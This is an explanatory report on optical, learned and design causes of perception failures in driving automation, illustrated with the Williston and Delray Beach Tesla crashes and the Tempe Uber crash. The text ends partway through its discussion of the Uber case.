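# Optical and learned causes of perception failures in driving systems on the road

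## How driving systems see, and three kinds of failure

A driving automation system uses sensors and software to do some or all of the work of driving a road vehicle. Perception is the part that turns sensor data into a list of objects with their classes and positions, and every later step depends on that list. If a truck is missing from the list, the car will not brake for it. If the list contains a traffic light that does not exist, the car may slow down on an open road. A Tesla drove under a semitrailer near Williston, Florida, in 2016 without braking, and a driver has filmed another Tesla displaying the moon as a yellow traffic light.

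People tend to explain such failures by saying either that glare or darkness kept the camera from recording the hazard, or that the camera recorded it well enough but the software, a neural network trained on examples, misinterpreted it. A third explanation, which gets less attention, is that the makers never intended the system to respond to that kind of hazard. The right repair depends on the cause. Better training won't help if the camera recorded only a blank patch, and a braking function whose rules leave out crossing traffic will still ignore it after a camera upgrade.

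The importance of perception depends on the level of automation. The engineers' association SAE International sorts systems into six levels, from 0 to 5, in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the usual reference. At Level 2 (partial automation), the system steers and controls speed while a human driver must watch the road. At Levels 3 to 5, the system performs the complete driving task. A Level 3 system may still prompt a human to take over, a Level 4 system must operate without human help within set limits, and a Level 5 system has no such limits. Automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes without the driver when it predicts an imminent crash, can be fitted to a car at any level.

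Those limits make up the operational design domain: the roads, speeds, weather and light in which the makers mean a system to work. A domain can exist on paper only. In 2016 Tesla's manual reserved Autosteer, the company's lane-keeping function, for highways with entry and exit ramps, but the firmware let drivers switch it on elsewhere, as NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) records. (The NTSB, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates single crashes in the United States.)

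### From the light source to the brakes

A car's camera has to handle a wide range of luminance, which measures how bright a surface looks from a given direction, in candelas per square metre (cd/m²). A matte surface that reflects a fraction ρ of the light falling on it has a luminance of ρE/π, where E is the incoming light in lux. A white trailer side that reflects 80 percent of 35,000 lux of daylight has a luminance of about 9,000 cd/m², while a pedestrian in dark clothes who reflects 5 percent of the 20 lux from distant headlights has a luminance of 0.3 cd/m².

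Fog, smoke, dust and spray scatter some of this light out of its path to the car and scatter other light into it, so contrast falls with distance. The light then passes through the windshield, which is part of the optics even if the camera's makers had no control over its shape. *Sensitivity analysis of AI-based algorithms for autonomous driving on optical wavefront aberrations* (2023) reports that the windshield's distortions most affect cameras with telephoto lenses and high-resolution sensors. These distortions reduce the information that software can recover.

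The lens adds flare, which is light that ends up in the wrong place. *ISETHDR* (Liu, Shah and Wandell, 2024), a simulation of driving scenes by researchers at Stanford and Ford, traces flare to two processes. Light scatters at the edge of the aperture and on dust and scratches, and it bounces between the glass surfaces. A modern coated surface reflects less than 1 percent of the light, and stray light has to bounce at least twice to reach the sensor, so any pair of surfaces usually passes on less than a ten-thousandth of the original. At night, headlights often exceed 6,000 cd/m². A ten-thousandth of that is 0.6 cd/m², which is twice the light from the pedestrian in dark clothes if it lands on the same pixels.

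Each pixel in the sensor collects photons for a fraction of a second, and it can collect too few or too many. Liu and colleagues estimate that a typical small pixel collects only a few dozen photons in a 16-millisecond exposure at 1 to 10 cd/m², a brightness common in large parts of a night scene. Photons arrive at random, so the count varies by about the square root of its average. If the average is 36, the count will often be off by 6, or 17 percent, even in a perfect sensor. In bright light, a pixel can reach its maximum value, which engineers call saturation. All areas brighter than that limit then look the same in the image.

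Changing the exposure time eases one of these problems but worsens the other. Liu and colleagues compared photographs of a night scene with simulated ones at exposures from 5 to 40 milliseconds. A cyclist and a motorcyclist were easier to make out at longer exposures, but at the longest, flare from the headlights behind them covered a significant part of both. Hardware can reduce this tradeoff, as Liu and colleagues showed by simulating a sensor with two light detectors in each pixel, the smaller one 100 times less sensitive. In a tunnel scene, the larger detector saturated at the opening, but the combined image kept its contrast throughout. Saturation therefore depends on the camera and its settings as well as the scene. The engineering association IEEE (2025) has published a standard for automotive camera image quality that covers flare, dynamic range and noise, so manufacturers can measure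 these limits before adding a trained model.

Software handles every step after the sensor. Detection registers that something is there, and classification assigns it a type, such as truck or cyclist. Tracking links detections over time into one object with a history and a speed, and path prediction extends that history a few seconds ahead. If the predicted path crosses the car's own, a planner or the AEB function brakes. Each step takes time. A car at 30 metres per second (67 mph) that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs 64 metres to stop, and half a second spent confirming a track adds another 15, so a correct detection at 50 metres comes too late for the car to stop. Some newer systems use a single network to turn images into a planned path, which makes the individual steps harder to inspect.

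Many cars carry sensors besides cameras. Radar sends out radio waves, and software works out distance from the delay of the echo and relative speed from its shift in frequency. Glare and darkness do not affect radar, and fog affects it only slightly, but its picture is coarse. A strong echo from straight ahead may come from a stopped car or from a sign gantry above the road. To reduce false alarms from objects like gantries, engineers have often written software that discounts stationary echoes.

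Lidar measures distance by emitting laser pulses and timing their reflections, which it builds into a three-dimensional cloud of points. It does not depend on daylight, so it avoids some camera failures, but not all. *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis* (Zendel, Huemer and colleagues, 2023) compared the two sensors using a public set of driving recordings from Audi. Software picked out frames with a degraded camera image, and people then inspected the matching lidar data. Of 2,691 overexposed frames, 2,462 showed no lidar degradation and only 4 showed strong degradation, partly because many of the overexposed pixels were bright sky, which returns no laser pulse anyway. Particles such as fog and road spray affected lidar much more often. Of the 639 frames that the software flagged for particles, 426 showed lidar degradation, which was strong in 181 of them. Very dark surfaces also return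 too little laser light, and transparent objects let the pulse through to whatever is behind them. The recordings contain only well-lit daytime scenes, so they cannot be used to measure how much lidar adds at night, when it would be expected to help most.

### Three causes and four tests

A failure has an optical cause if the light reaching the sensor, or the sensor's response to it, did not carry the information needed to see the hazard. It has a learned cause if the sensor data contained that information but a trained model missed or misread it. It has a design cause if a rule written by engineers, or the system's intended scope, kept the system from responding to something it could sense. For example, if a car hits a stopped truck because its software discards stationary radar echoes, the crash has a design cause regardless of the weather. Often the public record does not show which kind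 of cause applies, and the cause is then undetermined.

A trigger is the condition in the scene that set off the failure, as distinct from the cause. Low sun is a typical trigger, but its presence doesn't identify the cause, because it is compatible with all three. It can saturate the pixels around a pedestrian (optical). It can cast long shadows of a kind that was rare in the training data, so that the model misreads a clear image (learned). It can also activate a rule that switches a function off in glare (design).

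Four questions help to sort a case:

1. Was the hazard in the recorded sensor data?
2. Would a change of light alone have prevented the failure?
3. Could a better-trained model have succeeded on the same data?
4. Did the makers mean the system to respond?

The question about recorded data is the most direct and the hardest for outsiders to answer. It concerns what the sensor delivered to the software, and an online video clip is a poor substitute for that data because compression discards detail and a phone filming a dashboard introduces its own optical effects. If the hazard is clearly visible in the clip, the sensor data almost certainly contained it, but its absence from the clip is only weak evidence that the sensor data lacked it.

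Changing the light identifies a trigger. Suppose a car misses a parked trailer at sunset and stops for the same trailer at noon. Light then made the difference, but both an optical and a learned cause would produce that pattern, and a tester who stops there has not yet found out which. What separates them is the question about a better model. One way to answer it is to run other models on the same recording. A single success is enough to show that the information was there; a run of failures is weaker evidence, as all the models may share a blind spot. (A success also has to be a fair one. A model that reports a trailer in every frame will find this one too.)

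Scope is often the best documented of the four, because manuals, patents and letters to regulators cover it. It should be settled early. If a braking function was designed for cars ahead in the same lane and it doesn't brake for a crossing truck, that is no evidence of what the camera recorded.

### A trailer against the sky

In a hypothetical scene, the side of a white trailer has a luminance of 9,000 cd/m² and the sky behind it has a luminance of 10,000 cd/m². The contrast is the difference divided by the background, (9,000 − 10,000) / 10,000, or minus 10 percent, which is faint but usable in good light. If the camera's exposure makes its pixels saturate at 8,000 cd/m², it records both the trailer and the sky as 8,000, and the contrast in the image is zero.

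No model can detect the trailer from that image alone. A model computes its output from pixel values, and those values are the same with or without the trailer, so the output must be the same too. Because the cause is optical, more training cannot change this.

The argument depends on conditions that need checking in a real case. It assumes that the image shows only the trailer's side and the sky, but wheels, a shadow on the road or the dark underside of the trailer may be well below the saturation level and reveal the vehicle. Colour channels saturate separately, so a blue sky and a white panel might still differ in the red channel. Earlier frames or a second camera may also contain detail missing from this frame.

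Halving the exposure raises the pixels' saturation point to 16,000, so the camera records 9,000 against 10,000 and preserves the full 10 percent difference. If the model still labels the region as sky, and another model run on the same frame detects a trailer, the cause is learned. If the model detects a crossing truck but the braking function does not respond because engineers limited it to vehicles ahead in the lane, the cause is design. A witness at the roadside would describe the same scene in each case.

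If stray light (flare) adds 5,000 to both surfaces, their values become 14,000 and 15,000, a contrast of about minus 7 percent. If it adds 7,000, both reach the limit of 16,000 and the contrast is zero again. The shorter exposure also has a drawback, since it halves the photons from everything in shadow.

A modulo sensor would record the scene differently, because a pixel that fills up starts again from zero. With a limit of 8,000, the trailer would record as 1,000 and the sky as 2,000, and software would have to work out how many times each pixel had wrapped around. *High Dynamic Range Modulo Imaging for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) compares such measurements with ordinary images under heavy saturation, using versions of YOLOv10, a family of object-detection models. The modulo measurements improved detection without any retraining. This clearly demonstrates an optical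 cause, because only the data changed. An experiment to demonstrate a learned cause would keep the data fixed and change the model.

### Where the division comes from, and an objection

The split between the information in the light and the software's interpretation of it has a precedent in CV-HAZOP, a checklist of hazards for computer vision. In a hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), safety engineers divide a complex system into parts, list each part's parameters, and use guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "other than" to ask what happens if a parameter deviates in that way. In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied this method to a chain of light source, medium, object, observer (the optics and electronics) and algorithm. They combined 52 parameters with 17 guide words to produce 947 entries. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger say the work involved nine experts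 and took one year.

Applying "more" to the intensity of a light source gives overexposed objects. Applying "no" to an object's texture gives a uniform surface on which stereo cameras cannot find matching points. Reflections inside the lens can project the outline of the aperture onto the image, and an algorithm may mistake that outline for an object.

To test whether the list picks out real difficulties, the group marked hazardous areas in three sets of test images and ran six stereo-vision algorithms on them. Every algorithm made more errors in the marked areas than in the images as a whole, by factors from 1.05 to 2.23. However, the algorithms only estimated depth and did not recognise trucks or pedestrians, and results on the one set of road images were erratic because much of the reference data was missing.

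Zendel and colleagues define a hazard as anything that causes a loss of information, and they assign it to the point in the chain where it first occurs. Together, the links from light source to observer correspond roughly to the optical cause, and the algorithm to the learned cause. Design causes have no real counterpart in their list, which covers what a vision system can extract from a scene but not what a car should then do.

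An engineer might object that this division is artificial, because most failures need both a hard image and a weak model, and either easier light or a stronger model would have prevented them. For example, *Sensitivity analysis of AI-based algorithms for autonomous driving on optical wavefront aberrations* warns that if engineers train a model on images from a roof camera and then run it behind a windshield, the distortions can shift the images away from anything in the training data. A resulting failure would have two causes, the distortion from the glass and the lack of similar images in training.

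Distinguishing the trigger from the cause resolves most of this problem. If the slightly blurred image still contains the pedestrian, and a model trained on images taken through glass would find her, then the blur is the trigger and the cause is learned. If the blur has merged her with the background, the cause is optical. CV-HAZOP's rule of attributing a failure to the place where information is first lost needs a small change here, because some information is lost at every link and the rule would make nearly every crash optical. A crash should instead be attributed to the link at which the information stopped being enough.

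The objection still holds in part, because "enough" is a matter of degree. A pedestrian at night might differ from the background by 10 percent, while each pixel collects 36 photons and therefore has 17 percent noise. She can't be detected from any single pixel, but averaging over 100 pixels reduces the noise to 1.7 percent, about a sixth of her contrast. When she is farther away and covers only 4 pixels, the noise is 8 percent and she is barely distinguishable from it. If the car fails to detect her at both distances, the closer failure has a learned cause and the farther one has an optical cause. At some distances in between, the cause depends on how good a model one is willing to imagine, so those cases are better left undetermined.

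### What the NTSB and NHTSA decide

Most of the detailed public evidence on American crashes comes from two agencies, neither of which set out to answer these questions. The NTSB investigates individual accidents, determines their probable cause and issues safety recommendations. It does not assign fault and cannot order a recall, and the law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

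That power lies with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which looks for defects across a whole fleet. NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) describes the stages of an investigation. If complaints, manufacturers' reports or other data point to a possible defect, the agency opens a preliminary evaluation and writes to the manufacturer for documents and data. If it needs more information, tests or analysis, it moves to an engineering analysis and may run its own tests and question rival manufacturers. NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* gives targets of eight months for the evaluation and 18 for the analysis.

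NHTSA can close an investigation for lack of evidence. If it has enough evidence and the manufacturer has not acted, it may send a recall request, and it can eventually make a formal finding and order a recall. Manufacturers usually file a recall before NHTSA makes that finding. The legal test is whether a defect creates an unreasonable risk of a crash, or of death or injury in one. A regulator can meet that test by showing that cars keep hitting things in fog, without establishing whether the images from those cars contained the things they hit.

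The phrase "probable cause" can be misunderstood in a similar way. The NTSB uses it for the chain of events and decisions that produced an accident, rather than for a diagnosis of what went wrong inside the machine. For Williston, the NTSB named the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. The finding lists the system's operational design as a contributing factor but does not mention contrast or classification.

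Neither agency sorts its findings into optical, learned and design causes, so any such label on a crash is an inference from the agency's record and should be presented as one. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla in an engineering analysis, defines reduced visibility as conditions, such as airborne particles or light sources, that keep a system "from properly classifying objects or the pathway ahead". This definition doesn't separate optical from learned causes, since it would fit both a blank image and a usable image that the model misread. NHTSA also asks Tesla for the maximum detection distance and the maximum classification distance, each in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Figures like these would help distinguish an optical cause from a learned one but wouldn't settle the question, because identifying an object takes more detail than detecting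 it.

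## The 2016 Tesla trailer collision and its repetition in 2019

At 4:36 p.m. on 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was heading east at 74 mph on US Highway 27A near Williston, Florida, when an oncoming truck turned left across its path towards a side road. The car struck the right side of the truck's refrigerated semitrailer and passed underneath, which tore off the car's roof and killed its driver, Joshua Brown. The car then continued for 910 feet, through two fences and a utility pole. The airbags opened only at the pole, 8.4 seconds after the car hit the trailer, probably because the trailer had hardly slowed the car.

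Brown was using Tesla's Autopilot, which combines Autosteer with a cruise control that slows for vehicles ahead. Autopilot was on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, and in that time it detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. His last action was to raise the set speed to 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit, 1 minute 51 seconds before the impact. The NTSB found that the firmware classed US-27A, which has side roads and driveways, as a "preferred roadway" and allowed speeds of up to 90 mph on it, despite the manual's limits on Autosteer.

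### How much time there was

The road is straight there and falls gently from a crest 1,132 feet west of the intersection. At 74 mph a car covers 108.5 feet per second, so each driver had up to 10.4 seconds to see the other vehicle and respond. NHTSA's own team measured the lines of sight by putting similar vehicles on the road. Herrera (2018), in *Special Crash Investigations Program*, reports that the Tesla's driver could see the top of the truck from 1,417 feet and all of it from 961 feet, nearly 9 seconds away at that speed. Herrera concluded that Brown had at least seven seconds to react. A car at 74 mph that brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 260 feet, so braking as late as 2.4 seconds before the impact could still have prevented it.

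An automatic braking system had less time to react than a person did. A driver who sees a truck slow down in a turn lane can guess that it is about to turn, but software that reacts only to objects in the car's path cannot respond until the truck enters that path. The car hit the truck about 45 feet behind its front bumper. The truck's speed is unknown because someone drove it the next day and the engine computer's record of the crash was lost. If it was crossing at 11 mph, like the truck in the 2019 crash described below, its front entered the car's path less than three seconds before the impact. To stop the car in time, the software would have had to recognise the truck and brake within half a second of that moment, or else predict the turn. Braking later would still have made the impact less severe.

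The car did not brake. Its memory card held 53 kinds of data covering the previous 42 hours, and investigators found no sign that the system had identified the truck as either a moving hazard or a stationary object. The forward collision warning did not sound and the AEB did not act, although both were switched on. The cruise control had registered a vehicle ahead seven times during the trip, but not in the last 95 seconds.

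The card also contained camera images, but they had no timestamps and matched an earlier event unrelated to the crash. The most direct of the four tests, whether the hazard was in the recorded sensor data, therefore cannot be applied to Williston. No commercial tool could read the data that did survive, so the NTSB got them through Tesla, and the board complained that outsiders cannot verify such records without the manufacturer's help.

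### The white trailer and the overhead sign

Tesla published its explanation of the crash on its website on 30 June 2016, in a post titled "A Tragic Loss" according to The Truth About Cars' *NHTSA Investigating Tesla Model S Following Fatal 'Autopilot' Crash* (2016). Traffic Technology Today quotes Tesla's statement that neither Autopilot nor the driver "noticed" the trailer's white side against a "brightly lit sky". Tesla also mentioned the trailer's high ride height and its position across the road.

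The press quickly read a specific cause into Tesla's statement. DW's *Tesla admits first self-driving auto fatality* (2016) reported the next day that the camera had failed to distinguish the trailer from the sky. Tesla's own wording was vaguer. If Autopilot had not "noticed" the trailer, the camera may have recorded no contrast, a trained model may have taken a visible trailer for something harmless, or software may have registered an object and then discarded it. Tesla also said that the driver had not noticed the trailer, which suggests that it was hard to see. But the NTSB found that he was not attending to the road, for reasons it could not establish, so his failure to react is not evidence of poor visibility.

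Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, also wrote on Twitter that the radar tunes out anything that looks like an overhead road sign so that the car does not brake for signs. SiliconANGLE's *NHTSA investigating fatal crash where Tesla driver was using autopilot* (2016) quotes the post.

Mobileye, the Israeli company that supplied the camera's processing chip, gave a third account. Its spokesman Dan Galves told the news site Electrek that the AEB systems of the day were designed to prevent rear-end collisions, not to respond to vehicles crossing from the side. Mobileye planned to add detection of vehicles turning across the car's path from 2018. Tesla replied that it had designed Autopilot in-house, and that since January 2016 the car had been able to brake for anything that interrupted the ground plane ahead, provided the radar signature agreed. Tesla wrote that the car had not braked in this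 case because the trailer's white side was high and its radar signature was very similar to that of an overhead sign.

Within days the public had three explanations, based on contrast, a radar filter and the intended scope of the braking function. Only the contrast explanation is optical, and it is the one people still repeat.

### Was the trailer invisible to the camera?

Glare is easy to rule out. The weather was clear, and the NTSB worked out that the sun would have been high and behind the Tesla. A driver following the truck told investigators that sun glare was not a problem and that nothing blocked the view between the two vehicles. He was facing west, towards the sun, so he would have been more exposed to glare than the Tesla was.

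Low contrast can occur without glare. A white panel and a bright sky can look identical in an image if both saturate the camera's pixels. The sun's position makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. In the late afternoon, the sun was in the west and shone on the side of the trailer that faced the car, and a white panel in direct sunlight is usually brighter than the blue sky opposite the sun. A well-exposed image should have shown the difference, but an image exposed for a darker road surface might not have.

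The slope of the road raises further doubt about whether the trailer stood against the sky. The road drops by about 2.15 percent on the way to the intersection. If the trailer was 13.5 feet high, as American trailers usually are, and the camera sat 4.5 feet above the road, the camera was higher than the trailer's roof until the car was about 420 feet away (9 / 0.0215). From any greater distance, the background to the trailer was road, fields or trees. This is a rough estimate that the NTSB did not make, and it ignores the curves at the top and bottom of the hill. Over the last 420 feet, which took 3.9 seconds, the upper part of the trailer may well have stood against the sky. The car needed to brake during those seconds, so the estimate weakens Tesla's account but does not refute it. The trailer's wheels and its shadow on the road were never against the sky.

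The optical account is therefore possible, but the only published evidence for it is Tesla's own statement. The NTSB did not adopt it, and mentioned neither the colour of the trailer nor the brightness of the sky in its 13 findings.

### "Was not designed to, and did not"

The NTSB found that the car's automation "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck" as it crossed. The failure to identify the truck is equally consistent with an optical, a learned or a design cause, so only the statement about what the automation was designed to do helps distinguish between them.

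One of the car's two ways of triggering an emergency stop was to recognise a slow, stopped or braking vehicle ahead in its lane. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), the closing report of its defect investigation PE16-007, explains that the camera's chip, Mobileye's EyeQ3, classified targets using a large dataset of vehicle rear ends. The side of a trailer would not have been a "true" target in that dataset, so the system could have failed to recognise one as a vehicle even in a sharp, high-contrast image.

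With the cruise control on, the car could also brake for an object in its path that the camera detected but could not classify, but only if the radar detected it too. Radar measures speed only along the line between the car and the object. A truck crossing at right angles has almost no speed along that line, so its echo shows the same closing speed as a bridge or a sign gantry, and a filter that discards overhead signs may also discard a trailer. NHTSA makes a similar point in a footnote, saying that the radar was meant for vehicles moving in the same direction as the Tesla, which the truck was not.

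Engineers had good reason to require both sensors to agree. A car that brakes hard for overhead signs on a highway endangers whoever is behind it, and in 2016 the human driver was supposed to handle obstacles the system missed. Suppose each sensor alone raises a false alarm at one overhead sign in 1,000 and misses one real obstacle in 10. If their errors are independent, requiring agreement cuts false alarms to one sign in a million but raises missed obstacles from 10 to 19 percent (1 − 0.9 × 0.9).

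The rule also limits how much the trailer's white color can explain. If the radar filtered out the trailer, as Tesla and Musk both indicated, the car would not have braked even with a perfect camera image, so a darker trailer or an overcast sky would have made no difference.

Tesla's own reply to Mobileye casts doubt on the finding on scope. If the car was meant to brake for *anything* that interrupted the ground plane, that surely included a trailer across the road. NHTSA's report also notes that the system was designed to avoid stationary objects in its path when the cruise control was on. The makers did not mean the car to recognise a crossing truck, but they did mean it to brake for an unrecognised obstacle, though only when two sensors agreed, and one of those sensors had a filter that could remove the obstacle. Whether or not the trailer was within the system's scope, a rule or limit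 chosen by engineers kept the car from braking for it.

### Track tests and a finding of no defect

NHTSA opened its investigation on 28 June 2016, covering an estimated 43,781 cars. It ran its own tests instead of relying on the manufacturers' statements about crossing traffic. Soon after the crash, its testers drove a 2015 Model S and a 2015 Mercedes C300 on a test track, each towards a vehicle ahead that was stopped, moving slowly or braking. They repeated these rear-end tests with the driver in control, with adaptive cruise control on, and with both cruise control and lane centring on. Both cars avoided a collision in most of these tests.

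The testers then sent a realistic artificial vehicle across each car's path and, in a separate test, had it turn left in front of the car. Neither the Tesla nor the Mercedes responded effectively in either scenario.

The track tests are the best evidence from the 2016 investigation on the cause, because they reproduced the failure without the conditions at Williston. The target was not a white trailer under a Florida sky, and one of the cars was not a Tesla. The tests do not prove that the Model S failed at Williston for the same reason, since similar failures can have different causes. But if a car fails to respond to crossing vehicles on a test track, its failure to respond to one on the road hardly needs a special explanation.

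Earlier tests had made the result foreseeable. An industry research project on automatic braking, which NHTSA sponsored from 2007, ran crossing-path tests and reported that the system recognised the target "very late or not at all" because the target spent too little time in view. The researchers also worried that a system sensitive enough to catch crossing vehicles would brake when it shouldn't, and concluded that the feature was unlikely to reach the market soon. In 2016 NHTSA asked a dozen manufacturers and several large suppliers whether this had changed. None indicated that it had designed AEB to brake for crossing-path collisions in any car up to the 2016 model year.

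NHTSA closed the case on 19 January 2017 after finding no defect in the design or performance of Tesla's AEB or Autopilot, and no incident in which either system had failed to perform as designed. NHTSA was comparing the car with its design and with its competitors, and a car that drives under a trailer can pass that comparison if it was not designed to avoid doing so. The agency added that closing the investigation was not a finding that no safety defect existed.

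In its statement of probable cause, adopted that September, the NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield the right of way, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on vehicle automation, which resulted in his lack of reaction to the truck. It listed the automation's operational design as a contributing factor because it permitted his prolonged disengagement from driving and his use of the system in ways that conflicted with the manufacturer's guidance and warnings. The NTSB addressed why the camera and radar missed the trailer in a separate finding on the control system.

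### What Tesla changed

Tesla then worked on how its cars used radar. In July 2016, Fortune (2016) reported a post by Musk about using the existing radar "decoupled from camera", so that the two sensors would no longer have to agree. Version 8.0 of the software arrived in September. According to Electrek, it had access to six times as many radar objects as before and compared snapshots taken every tenth of a second to decide whether an object was real and likely to be hit. Signs and bridges remained difficult, because the radar picture often looks like a collision course where a sign stands on a rise in the road or the road dips under a bridge.

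In remarks that Fortune (2016) published that month, Musk said confidently that the radar would detect "anything metallic or dense" and start braking, and that data pooled from Tesla's whole fleet would help with false alarms. (Tesla later removed radar from its cars.) A semitrailer is metallic and dense, so a second collision of the same kind would be a fair test of the new approach.

### Delray Beach, 1 March 2019

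The 2019 collision happened less than three years after the first, on US Highway 441 in Delray Beach, Florida. At 6:17 a.m. a truck left a farm's private driveway, slowed at a stop sign without stopping, and began to cross the southbound lanes at about 11 mph. A 2018 Tesla Model 3 was approaching at 69 mph in a 55 mph zone. It hit the left side of the semitrailer just behind the middle, lost its roof, and coasted for another 1,680 feet. The Tesla's driver, Jeremy Banner, was killed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* and its preliminary report give these details.

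At Delray Beach, Banner switched on the cruise control 12.3 seconds before the impact and Autosteer 2.4 seconds after that. The car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. Insurance Journal's *Tesla, Drivers, Regulators All to Blame for Fatal Crash, Says Safety Board* (2020) reports that Tesla told the NTSB this was too short a time to trigger a warning. The driver at Williston, by contrast, had left the car to itself for minutes.

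The light was also completely different in 2019. The NTSB's summary gives the time of the crash but not the light conditions. On that date the sun rises in Delray Beach at about 6:45, so the truck was crossing nearly half an hour before sunrise, when the sky has barely begun to brighten. The brightly lit sky that Tesla offered as an explanation in 2016 therefore cannot explain both crashes. Other optical causes remain possible, since a camera can also fail in the dark because too little light reaches it.

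This time the car's forward-facing video survived. The NTSB's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY19FH008* uses it and surveillance video from the area to describe how the truck slowed as it crossed and blocked the Tesla's path. Neither the videos nor the data showed any evasive action by the car or the driver. If people could follow the truck's movement in the car's own video, then at some point the camera was recording enough to show that a truck was there. The report does not say how far away the truck was when it first became visible in that video.

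Tesla told the NTSB that the vision system "did not consistently detect and track the truck as an object or threat". The word "consistently" suggests that the system detected the truck some of the time but then lost it, or did not detect it for long enough to build a track. If so, at least some of the images contained enough information to detect the truck, and the failure occurred later, in the trained model or in the software that links its detections. But this is the manufacturer's summary, which would also be true if the system had detected nothing, and no frame-by-frame record is public.

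Tesla also told investigators that it had not designed the Model 3's collision warning and AEB to activate for crossing traffic or to prevent crashes at high speed. Bloomberg's *Tesla Failed to Fix Autopilot After Fatal Crash, Engineers Say* (2023) quotes 2021 testimony from Tesla engineer Chris Payne in a lawsuit by Banner's family. Payne said the company knew of the potential for cross traffic, but Autopilot "at the time was not designed to detect that". Another engineer, Nicklas Gustafsson, gave a similar account. According to the testimony, Tesla made no change between the two crashes to account for crossing traffic. The 2016 radar work evidently either was not meant to address crossing traffic or was not enough.

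The NTSB found that the probable cause of the Delray Beach crash was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation, almost the same wording it had used for Williston. As contributing factors, the board again cited an operational design that permitted the driver to disengage from driving, and it added Tesla's failure to limit the system to the conditions for which it was designed. After Williston, the board had recommended that NHTSA develop a way to verify that manufacturers build in such limits, and it now cited NHTSA's failure to do so as another contributing factor.

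A Florida appeals court considered the same limit in *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner* (Kuntz, 2025). The opinion reproduces the message that Banner had to accept before he first used Autosteer, which described it as meant for highways with a centre divider and no cross-traffic. The court held that his estate could not seek punitive damages, partly on the ground that the missing technology did not exist and that Tesla had never advertised it. Its absence in 2019 is debatable, given that Mobileye had announced detection of turning vehicles for 2018. The court was deciding how culpable Tesla was and made no finding about what the camera recorded.

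### A design cause, with gaps

The record supports a fairly firm inference that both crashes had a design cause, although neither the NTSB nor NHTSA stated that conclusion in those terms. For Williston, the inference rests mainly on the track tests, but also on the NTSB's finding, the rule that two sensors had to agree, and the survey of manufacturers. For Delray Beach, it rests on Tesla's statements to investigators and the engineers' testimony.

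Most of this account comes from companies with an interest in the answer, which is a fair reason for doubt. "We did not design it to do that" is a useful defence when a regulator is looking for defects, because a function that was never promised cannot have malfunctioned. The doubt is stronger for Delray Beach, where no independent track test of the Model 3 backs up Tesla's description. It is weaker for Williston, because NHTSA's testers watched two cars from competing manufacturers fail to respond to crossing vehicles, and Mobileye described the limit in public when Tesla was still citing the bright sky. The admission also worked against Tesla, since the NTSB and the Banner family both went on to ask why a system that could not handle crossing traffic would switch on where such traffic was present.

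A design cause does not rule out a second failure. The Model S's camera might also have produced a saturated image, or its model might have misread a good one, but there are no images from the crash to show which. At Delray Beach, the surviving video and the word "consistently" are weak evidence that the camera's part in the failure had a learned cause rather than an optical one. A better camera alone would not have been a reliable fix in either case, because the car would also have needed software that braked for a truck crossing its path.

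## The 2018 Uber pedestrian death in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors and software. The software had been driving for 19 minutes, and an Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed. Herzberg, who was 49, was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car.

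The first public explanation was darkness. Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, told the San Francisco Chronicle the next day that the collision would have been hard for a human or an automated driver to avoid because Herzberg "came from the shadows right into the roadway" (quoted in Jenkins, 2018, *Police Say Uber Is Likely Not at Fault*). Two days later the police released the dashcam video. IEEE Spectrum's *Video of Uber Self-Driving Car's Fatal Crash Raises More Questions* (2018) describes it as showing a pedestrian in black who seems to appear from nowhere on a dark street. Fortune (2018) wrote that the video raised questions about Moir's account of someone darting into traffic.

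Moir was talking about whether a driver could have avoided the crash, but people soon made a similar claim about the car's system. *Enabling Pedestrian Safety using Computer Vision Techniques*, published in May 2018, mentions reports that the system could not detect Herzberg because of the lighting, which would be an optical cause. But the road was brighter than the video suggests, and the sensors that first detected Herzberg did not need light from the street.

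### Street lights and a dark video

Six street lights stood within about 600 feet of the crash site, according to the NTSB's full investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The nearest two were 47 and 57 feet to the south, the direction the car came from, and both were working. The NTSB's earlier *Preliminary Report* had relied on the car's videos and placed Herzberg in a stretch that the street lights did not directly illuminate. But investigators who visited the site at the same time of night in the days after the crash found it considerably brighter than it looked on video. They concluded that the lights would have let an attentive operator detect her.

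Four days after the crash, Tempe police put an officer in dark clothes on the road with a bicycle, while another officer drove the Uber car towards her at 5 mph. The driver could see her from 637 feet, which a car at 45 mph covers in nearly ten seconds. The driver knew what to look for and was barely moving, so this figure overestimates the distance for ordinary driving. A later lighting study, which Wolf Technical Services carried out for the police, put the distance at 1,700 feet, with or without headlights. Phoenix New Times' *Road Lighting Was Ideal at Site of Fatal Uber Self-Driving Crash* (2019) published its findings. The light on the road was two to three times what a person with normal vision needs to make out colour and fine detail. Wolf's experts could not determine why the video was so underexposed.

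The dashcam belonged to a separate system for monitoring Uber's fleet, so we can infer little from its faults about what the driving software received. But the driving system had its own forward camera, and Herzberg also becomes visible in that camera's recording only about two seconds before the impact. The raw data may have held more than the recording shows. If it didn't, this camera had an optical problem for most of her crossing, even though a person in the driver's seat could have seen her.

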